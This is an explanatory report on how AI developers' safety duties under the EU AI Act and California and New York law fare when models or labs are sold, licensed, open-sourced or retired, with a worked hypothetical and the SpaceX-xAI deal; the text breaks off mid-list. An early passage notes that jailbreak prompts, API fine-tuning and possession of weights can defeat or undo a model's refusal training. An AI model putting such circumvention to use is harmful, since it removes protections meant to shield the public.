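# What happens to safety obligations when AI models are sold, licensed, open-sourced or retired

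## What is transferred, and what a safety obligation is

A company that trains a large AI model takes on duties to test it for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft, watch how customers use it, report serious incidents and keep its own published promises. Each is a safety obligation, meaning a duty to prevent, watch for, report or pay for harm from a model. The duty holder is the person or company that must perform the duty. Some of these duties are now law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to companies that offer general-purpose models since August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute on the most powerful models, as John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

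Such rules are easiest to apply while one company trains a model, keeps it and sells access to it. But investors buy AI companies, and developers license their models to other firms, post them for anyone to download, and retire old ones. What happens to the duties then depends partly on what was transferred.

### Weights and access

Most of these cases involve transferring a file that contains the model's weights. A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. The developer sets them in training by running huge numbers of examples through the model and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. NTIA, the US Department of Commerce agency that advises on telecommunications policy, describes weights as the numerical values that a model has learned in training and that determine its behaviour.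 A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run, copy and change the model. NTIA lists the usual changes: fine-tuning (further training on new data), quantization (storing the weights less precisely), pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging several models into one. These typically take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training, according to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

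Most customers never hold the weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receive only the answers. Because every request passes through its servers, the developer can filter harmful queries, restrict outputs, monitor for misuse and revoke access (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2024). These controls can fail. Users "jailbreak" models with cleverly worded prompts, and NTIA notes that fine-tuning through the API has defeated some safeguards. A developer that notices the abuse can still close the account, but it cannot shut off a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

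A hospital, for example, has good reason to want a model's file, because it can then run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else. That privacy also makes misuse harder to detect.

### Sale, licence, publication, retirement

In a *sale of the company*, a buyer acquires the company that trained the model. That developer keeps operating under its new owner, often with the same servers, staff and contracts. In a *sale of the weights*, the developer transfers the model file to another company, along with any code, documents and rights the buyer negotiated. The developer remains a separate business and may keep a copy of the weights.

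Under *licensed access*, the developer keeps ownership of the model and lets someone else use it on agreed terms, either through an API or by giving the customer a copy of the weights to run. Lawyers may call both of these a licence, but they differ greatly for safety purposes because only the second gives the customer the weights. *Publication*, which is in practice irreversible, means posting the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence that may forbid certain uses.

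*Retirement* differs from selling, licensing and open-sourcing because it need not involve a transfer. The developer stops offering the model and may delete or keep the weights. Anyone else who has a copy can still run it.

The statutes often use one word for several of these. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...", which covers both API access and downloads. The EU's term, "placing on the market", also covers APIs, downloads and cloud services, according to the European Commission. So a developer that offers its model through an API and one that releases it for download can come under the same duty on release, though only the first can still switch its model off.

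### Where an obligation comes from

Safety obligations have four sources: statute, contract, public promise and liability law. They differ most in who can enforce them.

Public authorities enforce nearly all of the AI safety statutes. In the EU, only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. In California, the Attorney General enforces the law and can recover up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as republished on Public.Law. New York's law allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's text of *S. 8828*. A state office can add $1,000 for each day that a required disclosure is missing,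 under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, also republished on Public.Law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Private citizens can do little to enforce these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini compared the three state laws and found that New York's and Illinois's expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's has no express bar, but only the state can seek civil penalties under it. It authorises private suits only by employees who suffer retaliation after reporting a danger.

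*Contract.* A contract binds its parties, and as a rule only they can sue on it. A developer can sue a licensee for breaking a use restriction (a clause that forbids certain uses), and a licensee can sue a developer for failing to supply promised safety updates. A third party harmed by the model usually can't sue under the contract. Even for the parties, the remedy may be weak, because the behavioural terms in AI licences "can be hard to enforce", according to NTIA.

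Developers also make public promises in published policies. The Carnegie primer describes the common form as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development until they are. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published such policies by 2024. Such a promise has no counterparty who can sue for performance. Ordinary consumer law offers a remedy against deception. In New York, for example, private plaintiffs can bring claims only for deceptive practices, while the attorney general can also pursue unfair or abusive ones, according to the law firm Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026).

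The new state laws have made some of these promises legally binding. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a frontier framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and penalise them if they fail to follow it. Both states also forbid materially false statements about compliance. These duties apply only to companies that meet the statute's definition, which a buyer might not meet.

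*Liability law.* The last source is the general law of negligence and defective products, which lets people sue for compensation after they have been harmed. The claimant has to connect the harm to the defendant. The AI statutes mostly leave this law unchanged. New York's duties are "cumulative" with those under other law, and the Commission's guidelines do not cover EU liability rules. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, which is much easier to argue once somebody else has the model.

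### Person, activity or thing

To work out what a sale does to a duty, one also needs to know what the duty is fixed to.

Most of the Californian and New York duties fall on the "frontier developer", roughly someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Because this status depends on who did the training, selling the model does not remove it from the seller or give it to the buyer.

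Other duties attach to an activity. The EU's rules bind the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Training a model privately does not by itself make a company a provider. New York has a rule that depends on both the activity and who carries it out. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

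A duty could instead attach to the model and bind whoever currently holds it. American law on contaminated land works roughly like this, and can make the present owner pay to clean up pollution that an earlier owner caused. AI law has very few duties of this kind. The closest example is again New York's disclosure statement, which a developer must renew "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". It is unclear whether this requirement covers a buyer that has never trained a model, because the filing rule applies to large frontier developers, while the penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates a frontier model without the required filing.

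### What a duty holder needs

A company can owe safety obligations that it is unable to meet, because most of them require knowledge of the model, control over its use, and money.

Knowledge covers what went into the training, which tests the model failed, and which safeguards are in place, where, and why. Some of this is written down. The EU requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give a separate set to companies that build on the model, so part of the knowledge moves with the product. Much of the rest is probably known only to the people who did the work.

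Control is the ability to see what users are doing and to stop it, by the methods an API allows. Developers need it as much to report incidents as to prevent them, because a developer that cannot see how its model is being used will tend to learn of incidents from news reports.

A developer needs money to hire testers and security staff and, if something goes wrong, to pay fines and damages, so fining a company with no assets accomplishes little. California's legislature took this into account by placing the strictest duties on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The statute also requires an annual review to keep the category limited to "well-resourced" developers.

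The table gives the usual effect of each transfer on the *original developer*. Contract terms can shift any of these entries.

| Transfer | Knowledge of the model | Control over its use | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | Kept, unless key staff leave | Kept, under the new owner's orders | Kept, but the new owner can move it elsewhere |
| Sale of the weights | Kept for the version sold | Lost, except over any copy it retains | Gains the price, loses future income |
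| Licence through an API | Kept | Kept | Kept, plus fees |
| Licence with a copy of the weights | Kept for the version supplied | Mostly lost; contract rights remain | Kept, plus fees |
| Publication | Kept for the original, not for altered versions | Lost over every downloaded copy | Kept, but copies may earn it nothing |
| Retirement | Fades as staff move on | Complete if no one else has a copy | Income from the model ends |

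The money column is the least reliable, because a lab that sells its only valuable model and distributes the proceeds to its shareholders may have no money left to pay a claim brought a year later.

### Model M

An invented case makes the rules easier to test. Lab A trains a language model, Model M, with 1 trillion parameters (another word for weights) on 20 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The laws measure a model by its training compute, the count of arithmetic operations used in training, abbreviated FLOP. The standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

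6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about four more. M's proportions are realistic. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates, by one of its methods, that a model of 1 trillion parameters makes best use of its compute when trained on 26.5 trillion tokens with 1.59 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also six times the parameters times the tokens.

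At 1.2 × 10^26, M is 20% above the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. It is also 12 times the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that a model belongs to its most demanding class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The margin over the state threshold is thin and depends on the model's design. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study that estimates the emissions from training, puts the multiplier between 5 and 8 depending on architecture, with 6 as the default for models of M's type. At 5, M would be at exactly 10^26 and the state laws would not apply, because they cover only models above that figure. The study also counts only the active parameters in a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses a fraction of its weights for any given token. If M used a tenth of its weights for each token, the estimate would drop to 1.2 × 10^25, far below the state threshold and only just above the EU one.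 So let M be a model that uses all its weights for every token, with 6 as the right multiplier.

Lab A earns more than $500 million a year, has published a frontier framework, and offers its model M to customers in Europe and the United States through an API. Company B, which has never trained a model, wants M. It could buy Lab A, buy the weights, license M, or download M if Lab A publishes it. Some of these routes would give B all the practical control over M, while the statutes would still apply to Lab A because it trained M. The question for each of Lab A's duties, on each route, is whether the duty passes to B, stays with Lab A, or lapses.

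## Whom AI safety laws hold responsible

Whether Company B has safety obligations for Model M depends mostly on how each statute defines the companies it covers, such as "developers" or "providers". If buying M's weights doesn't make B one of those companies, B can run the model without taking on that statute's duties. New York once had a rule for this case but later dropped it.

### New York's transfer rule

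New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has had two versions. The legislature passed the original in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

The 2025 version of the act put its duties on a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. The definition also covered sales. If a developer transferred the "full intellectual property rights of the frontier model", including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient would "be considered the large developer" and would have to meet the act's requirements from then on, according to the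 text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*.

Under that rule, an outright sale of M would have made B the large developer if M's training had cost enough to qualify. This would have been true even if B had never trained a model and had little revenue.

A seller could fairly easily avoid the rule by keeping some of the rights. If Lab A kept the right to use M internally, for example, B did not become the large developer. Lab A remained a large developer, so it was still responsible for M.

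Some lawyers read the clause more narrowly. It came directly after an exemption for universities doing academic research, and Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* presents it as a limit on that exemption. A summary in the National Law Review goes further and says universities lose the exemption if they transfer a model to a commercial company. The wording supports neither reading. The clause applied to any "person" who transferred a model, which includes both Lab A and a university, and it changed the recipient's status.

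The amendment repealed the whole article and put a new one in its place. These are the differences that matter most for a sale:

| | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute | Trained, or began training, a frontier model; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |
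| Notice of a sale | No rule in the definitions | Disclosure statement due for renewal |
| A company's own use of a model | Counts as deploying it | Does not count as deploying it |
| Smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if its compute cost over $5 million | Covered only if it passes 10^26 operations itself |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

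No public explanation for dropping the transfer rule has surfaced. The findings that open the amending bill cover catastrophic risk, disclosure and incident reporting (New York State Senate). In her approval message, Hochul objected that the original imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025), which has no obvious connection with sales. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsors lost several provisions in the negotiations, including a ban on releasing unsafe models and a test based on computing cost instead of revenue, but it does not list the transfer rule among them.

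The most likely explanation is that the transfer rule was left out by accident. Route Fifty reports that Hochul opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53, which has no transfer rule, and that legislators then bargained to restore provisions. They may not have noticed that this one was missing. But the final law requires a new disclosure when a model changes hands, which California's does not, so someone involved in the drafting had thought about sales.

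### Does Company B owe anything in New York?

Suppose B buys M's weights and every right in them from Lab A in 2027, and runs the model for customers in New York. The argument that B owes nothing uses the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026):

1. The main duties are to publish a frontier framework and follow it, to publish a report on each new model, and to report serious incidents. They fall on a "frontier developer" or a "large frontier developer".
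2. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that isn't a frontier developer cannot be a large one.
3. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations.
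4. B has never trained a model or begun to train one.
5. Nothing in the article passes the seller's status to the buyer.
6. So B is not a frontier developer and owes none of the main duties.

The first three premises follow the text closely. The repeal helps B with premise 5, because a court might hesitate to read a rule back into the law after the legislature had removed it. The repeal would be stronger evidence if the legislature had given a reason for it.

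The affiliate rule doesn't change who is responsible, because the article uses the term "affiliate" only to add up revenue. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Buying only the weights doesn't make B an affiliate of Lab A. If B buys Lab A itself, Lab A becomes B's subsidiary but is still the frontier developer and keeps the duties. B's revenue then counts towards Lab A's $500 million threshold, which could move a small lab into the stricter class.

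An earlier version of the 2025 bill, published on the New York State Senate's site, directed courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies if they had structured themselves "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure would frustrate recovery of penalties or damages. The final law contains no such instruction.

Revenue alone cannot bring B under the law either. A bank that earns $50 billion a year but has never trained a model is not covered. The revenue test matters more for Lab A, because it uses the previous year's revenue. If Lab A sells M, its only product, in June 2027, its 2026 revenue keeps it in the large class for the rest of 2027. Its 2027 revenue, which may include the price of the model, could keep it there through 2028. In 2029 it could leave the large class, and its duty to maintain a framework would end. Lab A would still be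 a frontier developer, because it "has trained" a frontier model and the definition has no end date.

It is less certain that Lab A's remaining duties would still cover M. A developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models". If "its" refers to the models a developer owns, the sale ends Lab A's duty to report incidents involving M without giving that duty to B. If it refers to the models a developer made, Lab A must still report them. The definitions slightly favour the second reading, because they describe the danger of a model escaping the control of "its frontier developer or user", and a model's frontier developer is whoever trained it.

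#### If B trains M further

The rule on counting compute is a bigger problem for B. The law counts the compute used in the original training run plus that used in any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If B fine-tunes M with 10^24 operations, the total is 1.21 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. Since fine-tuning is a form of training, B has arguably trained a frontier model, in which case premise 4 no longer holds.

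B's best reply is that the definition in premise 3 requires that "the person has used" enough computing power, and B has used only 1% of the threshold. New York's attorney general could answer that the threshold is a combined total, so anyone who adds to a frontier model is treated as having used all the compute behind it. But then any small firm that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would become a frontier developer, which legislators seem unlikely to have intended. That reading would also give the words "the person has used" very little effect. The better reading is probably that B must use more than 10^26 operations of its own to become a frontier developer, or about 83% of what Lab A used on M.

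That reading leaves a gap, though. Suppose Lab A trained a smaller model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and sold it to B, which trained it with another 0.2 × 10^26. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but it has no frontier developer because neither company used more than 10^26 operations.

The attorney general could also rely on the definition of "person", which includes any "group of persons acting in concert". If B had paid for M's training under an agreement to take over the finished model, Lab A and B could plausibly count as one group that trained it. This argument would be much harder to make about a buyer that first approached Lab A a year after training ended.

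#### The disclosure statement

B's position is weakest under the disclosure rule in the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The rule requires large frontier developers to file, but its penalty applies to "any person", so someone could argue that B must file too. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the definitions don't include.

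The penalty may apply only to large frontier developers. It covers only a missing disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires disclosures only from those developers. The required contents of the statement fit this reading, since they include the developer's identity, offices and main owners. However, the legislature wrote "any person" in the penalty provision, while the rest of the section refers to large frontier developers by name, and courts usually try to give different words different meanings. Neither argument deserves much weight because the section is loosely drafted. For example, it refers to an "owner" and to "registration", but the definitions explain neither term.

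Even if B lost this argument, it would only have to file a statement and pay a share of the state office's running costs, or risk the daily penalty, which comes to about $365,000 a year. It would not have to test M or adopt a framework.

Under the renewal rule, a sale of M triggers a new statement, but the listed contents don't include the buyer's name. Lab A could therefore file a new statement about itself without telling the state who now holds M. The office could fix this without new legislation, because it decides what further information the statement must contain. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly companion to the amending bill, also lets the office make rules to carry out the article. It is much more doubtful that the office could use those rules to make B a frontier developer, since the statute itself defines the term.

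If investors buy Lab A's shares instead, Lab A still owns M and this trigger does not apply. Lab A would probably still have to file again if its main owners changed, because the statement lists them and any material change to it requires renewal.

So the argument succeeds on the main duties, though B may still have to file a disclosure. However, it works only for a buyer like B. A rival lab that already counted as a large frontier developer would need a current disclosure to operate *any* frontier model, including one it had bought. It would also have its own framework, which must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". Whether that phrase covers a purchased model depends on the same question of ownership or authorship.

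### California

California's SB 53 leads to the same result. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The operative words, quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, are the same as New York's, and Premises 1 to 5 apply almost unchanged.

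The replies to them do too. Affiliates count only towards the $500 million revenue threshold. SB 53 also adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so B's fine-tuning of M would raise the same dispute over whose compute counts, and the model that two companies trained one after the other would again have no frontier developer.

B faces less legal risk over disclosure in California than in New York. SB 53 does not require a disclosure statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which compares the two laws. B has no filing to renew after a sale, and SB 53 has no penalty clause aimed at "any person" who operates a model. California officials might not learn that M had been sold.

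Morrison Foerster also notes that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such express limit and may reach developers elsewhere. Lab A could therefore be answerable in California wherever it is based, but B falls outside the definition regardless of location.

SB 53's whistleblower protections depend on the same definition, because they cover only people who work for frontier developers. If Lab A's safety engineers moved to B with the model, they would be working on the same weights for an employer the statute does not cover. Other employment law might still protect them.

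California may have meant to leave companies like B out. One aim of the Department of Technology's annual review is to keep "frontier developer" applying to developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A company that has only bought a model doesn't fit that description well. The department could use the review to raise the problem with the legislature each year, but the legislature would have to change the definition.

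### The EU's provider

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a model's provider as the person or organization that develops the model, or has it developed, and also places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it.

"Placing on the market" means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means any supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Companies can therefore make a model available many times but place it on the market only once.

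Suppose B buys M, renames it and sells access to it in Germany. B is using its own name, as the definition requires. But B did not develop M or have it developed, at least in the ordinary sense of commissioning the work. Lab A had already been offering M to European customers through its API, so B's sale was not the first supply.

It is hard to argue under the Commission's guidelines that renaming M creates a new model, with B as its first supplier. The guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on general data. They count later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. Retraining M could make B the provider of a modified version, and the guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original compute for that, but renaming M changes no weights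 and uses no compute.

Lab A therefore probably remains M's provider after the sale. M is in the systemic-risk class, and some duties in that class continue as long as the model is on the market. So Lab A would have to keep assessing the risks of a model that another company runs and that Lab A may no longer possess. B would have only the duties that come with the product it builds. If it offers M as a chatbot, for example, it must normally make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

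A reasonable argument against this is that if Lab A closed after the sale, M would have no functioning provider while B went on selling it across Europe. The Commission might avoid that outcome by reading "has a model developed" to include buying a finished model, but the guidelines do not settle whether the phrase covers that.

The Act's treatment of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, makes the broad reading harder to defend. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. A similar rule for general-purpose models would make B a provider, but the Act doesn't have one.

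B's position would be worse if Lab A had never offered M in Europe. The German launch would then be the first supply, under B's name, and the only missing element would be development. The guidelines treat a company as a model's provider if it builds the model into a system and sells the system in the EU even though the developer clearly excluded that market. By analogy, B would probably be M's provider too. Oddly, B could then owe more in Europe for a model new to the market than for the same model after Lab A had sold it there for a year.

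### What is in force

The EU's duties on general-purpose models already apply, but providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline also depends on when a model was first supplied, so if Lab A had placed M on the market in June 2025, the later deadline would apply, and a relaunch by B would presumably not bring it forward.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is also in force. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

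New York's law is not yet in force. The original act was to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, which the law firm Alston & Bird gives as 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Hochul signed an amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2027. For about a week in March, then, New York had a rule on paper that made buyers responsible for frontier models, but it is unlikely to have affected any sale. The rule will not return in January, because the replacement article takes effect then instead.

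The federal government has threatened both state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act. Berman and Oberfield considered the success of such lawsuits an open question.

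An executive order does not repeal a state statute. Only an act of Congress or a valid federal rule can override one (pre-emption), and courts decide whether the federal and state laws conflict. In April 2026 Wiley said New York's law was in tension with the administration's push for federal legislation, but so far that conflict is only political. New York has carried on as though its law will survive. Hochul signed the amendment more than three months after the order, and Public.Law's copy of one section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), still gave the January date when checked on 10 November 2026.

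The amendment also provides that if a court strikes down one section, the others remain in force. For example, New York could lose the disclosure statement requirement, which is its only rule that mentions the sale of a model, but keep the framework and reporting duties.

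## When the developer or its weights are sold

The frontier statutes mostly do not cover a company that has only bought a model, so Company B's obligations after a deal depend largely on corporate law and on its contract with Lab A. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and owe duties. B can acquire Lab A itself or acquire assets from it, such as Model M's weights. In most deals Lab A's obligations stay with Lab A, but B may end up controlling Lab A, or Lab A may lose the staff and money it needs to meet them.

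| Form of deal | What B receives | Where Lab A's obligations go by default |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Ownership of Lab A | Stay with Lab A, which B now controls |
| Direct merger | Everything Lab A had; Lab A ceases to exist | Pass to B |
| Triangular merger | Ownership of Lab A, which survives as a subsidiary | Stay with Lab A |
| Asset purchase | The weights and whatever else the contract lists | Stay with Lab A, except those B agrees to take |
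| Licence plus hiring | A right to use M and most of the staff | Stay with Lab A, which has few people left |
| Bankruptcy sale | The weights, with a court order against old claims | Stay with Lab A, which pays what it can and closes |

### Buying the company

Suppose B buys all of Lab A's shares. Lab A still owns M and runs the API. Its customer contracts, its frontier framework and any lawsuits against it continue, because only its shareholders have changed. The main exception is a contract that lets the other side cancel after a change of control.

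B does not take on those obligations itself. Shareholders, including parent companies, are not normally liable for their company's obligations. Courts will "pierce the corporate veil" and hold an owner liable if it has abused the separation, for example by mixing the two companies' money, but they rarely do so. However, B chooses Lab A's directors and sets its budget, so it could cut the safety team from 80 people to 10 while all the obligations stayed with Lab A.

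In a direct merger, Lab A would cease to exist as a separate company and B would survive. Delaware's merger statute, which governs many American technology companies, transfers all the "debts, liabilities and duties" of the absorbed company to the survivor. That could make B a frontier developer even though it has never trained a model. B could argue that the state AI laws apply to whoever did the training and don't mention mergers. A court would probably reject that argument, because otherwise any developer could shed its duties by merging into a shell company.

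Buyers who don't want to inherit liabilities often use a triangular merger, in which the buyer creates an empty subsidiary that merges with Lab A. In the "reverse" version, Lab A survives the merger and keeps its obligations, as it would in a share purchase.

#### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Investors in xAI received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026).

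SpaceX's acquisition of xAI was apparently a reverse triangular merger. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) describes it that way but cautions that public information about the structure is indirect because both companies were private. Unnamed people familiar with the deal gave the same account in The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), which adds that xAI's debts, legal liabilities and contracts remain separate from its parent's. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, says in Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* that when the target becomes a subsidiary, none of its earlier liabilities "necessarily become liabilities of the parent".

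SpaceX does not appear to have announced any safety commitment of its own with the deal. The best public evidence of who holds the safety obligations is the frontier framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, almost five months after the deal. The framework commits "xAI LLC" to a full assessment of systemic risks at least once a year, and to releasing a model only if the company finds those risks acceptable. The subsidiary made these promises, but SpaceX controls the money needed to keep them. That control matters more than usual because SpaceX told investors that its AI segment had made significant operating losses since it began.

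The separation may not last. On 6 May Elon Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the business took the name SpaceXAI in July. The new name does not affect its obligations, but a dissolution could affect them greatly, depending on how SpaceX carried it out. If SpaceX merged xAI into itself, it would probably take on xAI's duties along with its debts. If it moved the weights to another subsidiary and then wound xAI up, the company that trained Grok would no longer exist, and the company running it might never have trained anything. The June framework suggests that xAI LLC still existed then, and whether it has since been dissolved is unclear.

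The deal probably didn't change the outcome of the state laws' revenue test. SpaceX's prospectus treats the two companies as under common control before the merger, so they were probably already affiliates whose revenue counted together. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX's first filing named the EU's AI Act and the California and New York statutes as particular risks for xAI.

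A company's staff can change even if the legal entity stays the same. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that integrating an acquired business can bring "loss of knowledge", and said that many of the steps to integrate xAI, including suitable controls and procedures, were incomplete in June, though these may not be safety controls. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that the filing had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders and a March post in which Musk described rebuilding xAI from its foundations.

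### Buying only the weights

In an asset purchase, B and Lab A list what B is buying and which obligations, if any, it takes over. Anything not on the list stays with Lab A. One reason for this rule is that Lab A still exists and now holds the purchase price, so people with claims can still sue it. The other is that few companies would buy a used factory, a patent or a model if every unknown claim against the last owner came with it.

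The first reason no longer applies if Lab A distributes the sale proceeds to its shareholders and closes. American courts have therefore developed exceptions under the doctrine of successor liability. New York's highest court listed four in *Schumacher v. Richards Shear Co.* (1983), and most states use a similar list.

The simplest is *assumption*, where B is responsible for whatever it agreed to take on, expressly or by its conduct. If the contract says that B takes over Lab A's agreements with M's customers, B must supply the safety updates promised in them. The parties cannot use a contract to release Lab A from a statutory duty. Lab A can pay B to watch for incidents involving M, but if B fails and the duty was Lab A's, the state can still penalise Lab A.

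A court can also treat an asset sale as a *de facto merger*, meaning a merger in everything but name. Courts usually look for four things:

- the seller's owners become owners of the buyer;
- the seller stops trading and dissolves soon afterwards;
- the buyer takes on the debts needed to keep the business running;
- the staff, managers, premises and operations carry on.

Many courts treat the first as essential, so the method of payment matters a great deal. If B pays $2 billion in its own shares, hires Lab A's staff and keeps M running while Lab A dissolves, a court could well hold B responsible for Lab A's debts. If B pays the $2 billion in cash instead, it probably won't be responsible for them.

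*Mere continuation* covers a company that is really the seller under a new name, with the same owners and directors. B doesn't fit because it is an independent firm, but a new company set up by Lab A's founders to hold the weights might qualify.

The fourth exception is *fraud*, where the parties made the deal to escape the seller's obligations. Suppose Lab A faces a $500 million claim and sells M, worth $2 billion, to a friendly company for $100 million. Creditors could ask a court to undo the transfer or make the buyer pay. They would have a good case even without proof of intent, because fraudulent transfer law also covers sales far below value that leave the seller insolvent.

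California has added a fifth exception for defective products. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), a man fell from a ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had kept making the same ladders under the same name, with the same staff and equipment. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable for the man's ladder, even though the buyer had not made it. Anyone injured by M before the sale could argue by analogy that B should pay, because B bought M and its reputation and made Lab A's closure possible. But courts have not settled whether a language model counts as a product, and New York's highest court rejected this exception in *Semenetz v. Sherling & Walden* (2006).

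Some states allow a company to split up instead of selling its assets. Under Texas law, a company can divide into two and decide which assets and liabilities go to each. Johnson & Johnson used that law in 2021 to put its talc-injury claims into a new subsidiary, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy case in 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. A Texas AI developer could try to put its weights in one company and its liabilities in the other, though creditors could challenge the split as a fraudulent transfer.

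Successor liability would do less for AI safety than this list suggests. Courts developed it to decide who pays existing debts and compensation claims, but many of Lab A's safety obligations are continuing tasks, such as watching for misuse and updating a framework each year. A court that found a de facto merger could order B to compensate anyone M had already harmed. No court has decided whether B would also be treated as a frontier developer, with a framework to publish next January.

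### Taking the staff and a licence

Since 2024, several large companies have hired an AI developer's key people and licensed its technology, while the developer itself continued to exist. Microsoft did this with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi.

Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024 that it had hired several former Inflection employees. They amounted to almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, as the UK merger regulator found in the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Four agreements went with the hiring:

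- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on that date.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged Inflection's line of credit.
- Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection a team of its own former employees for a transition period.

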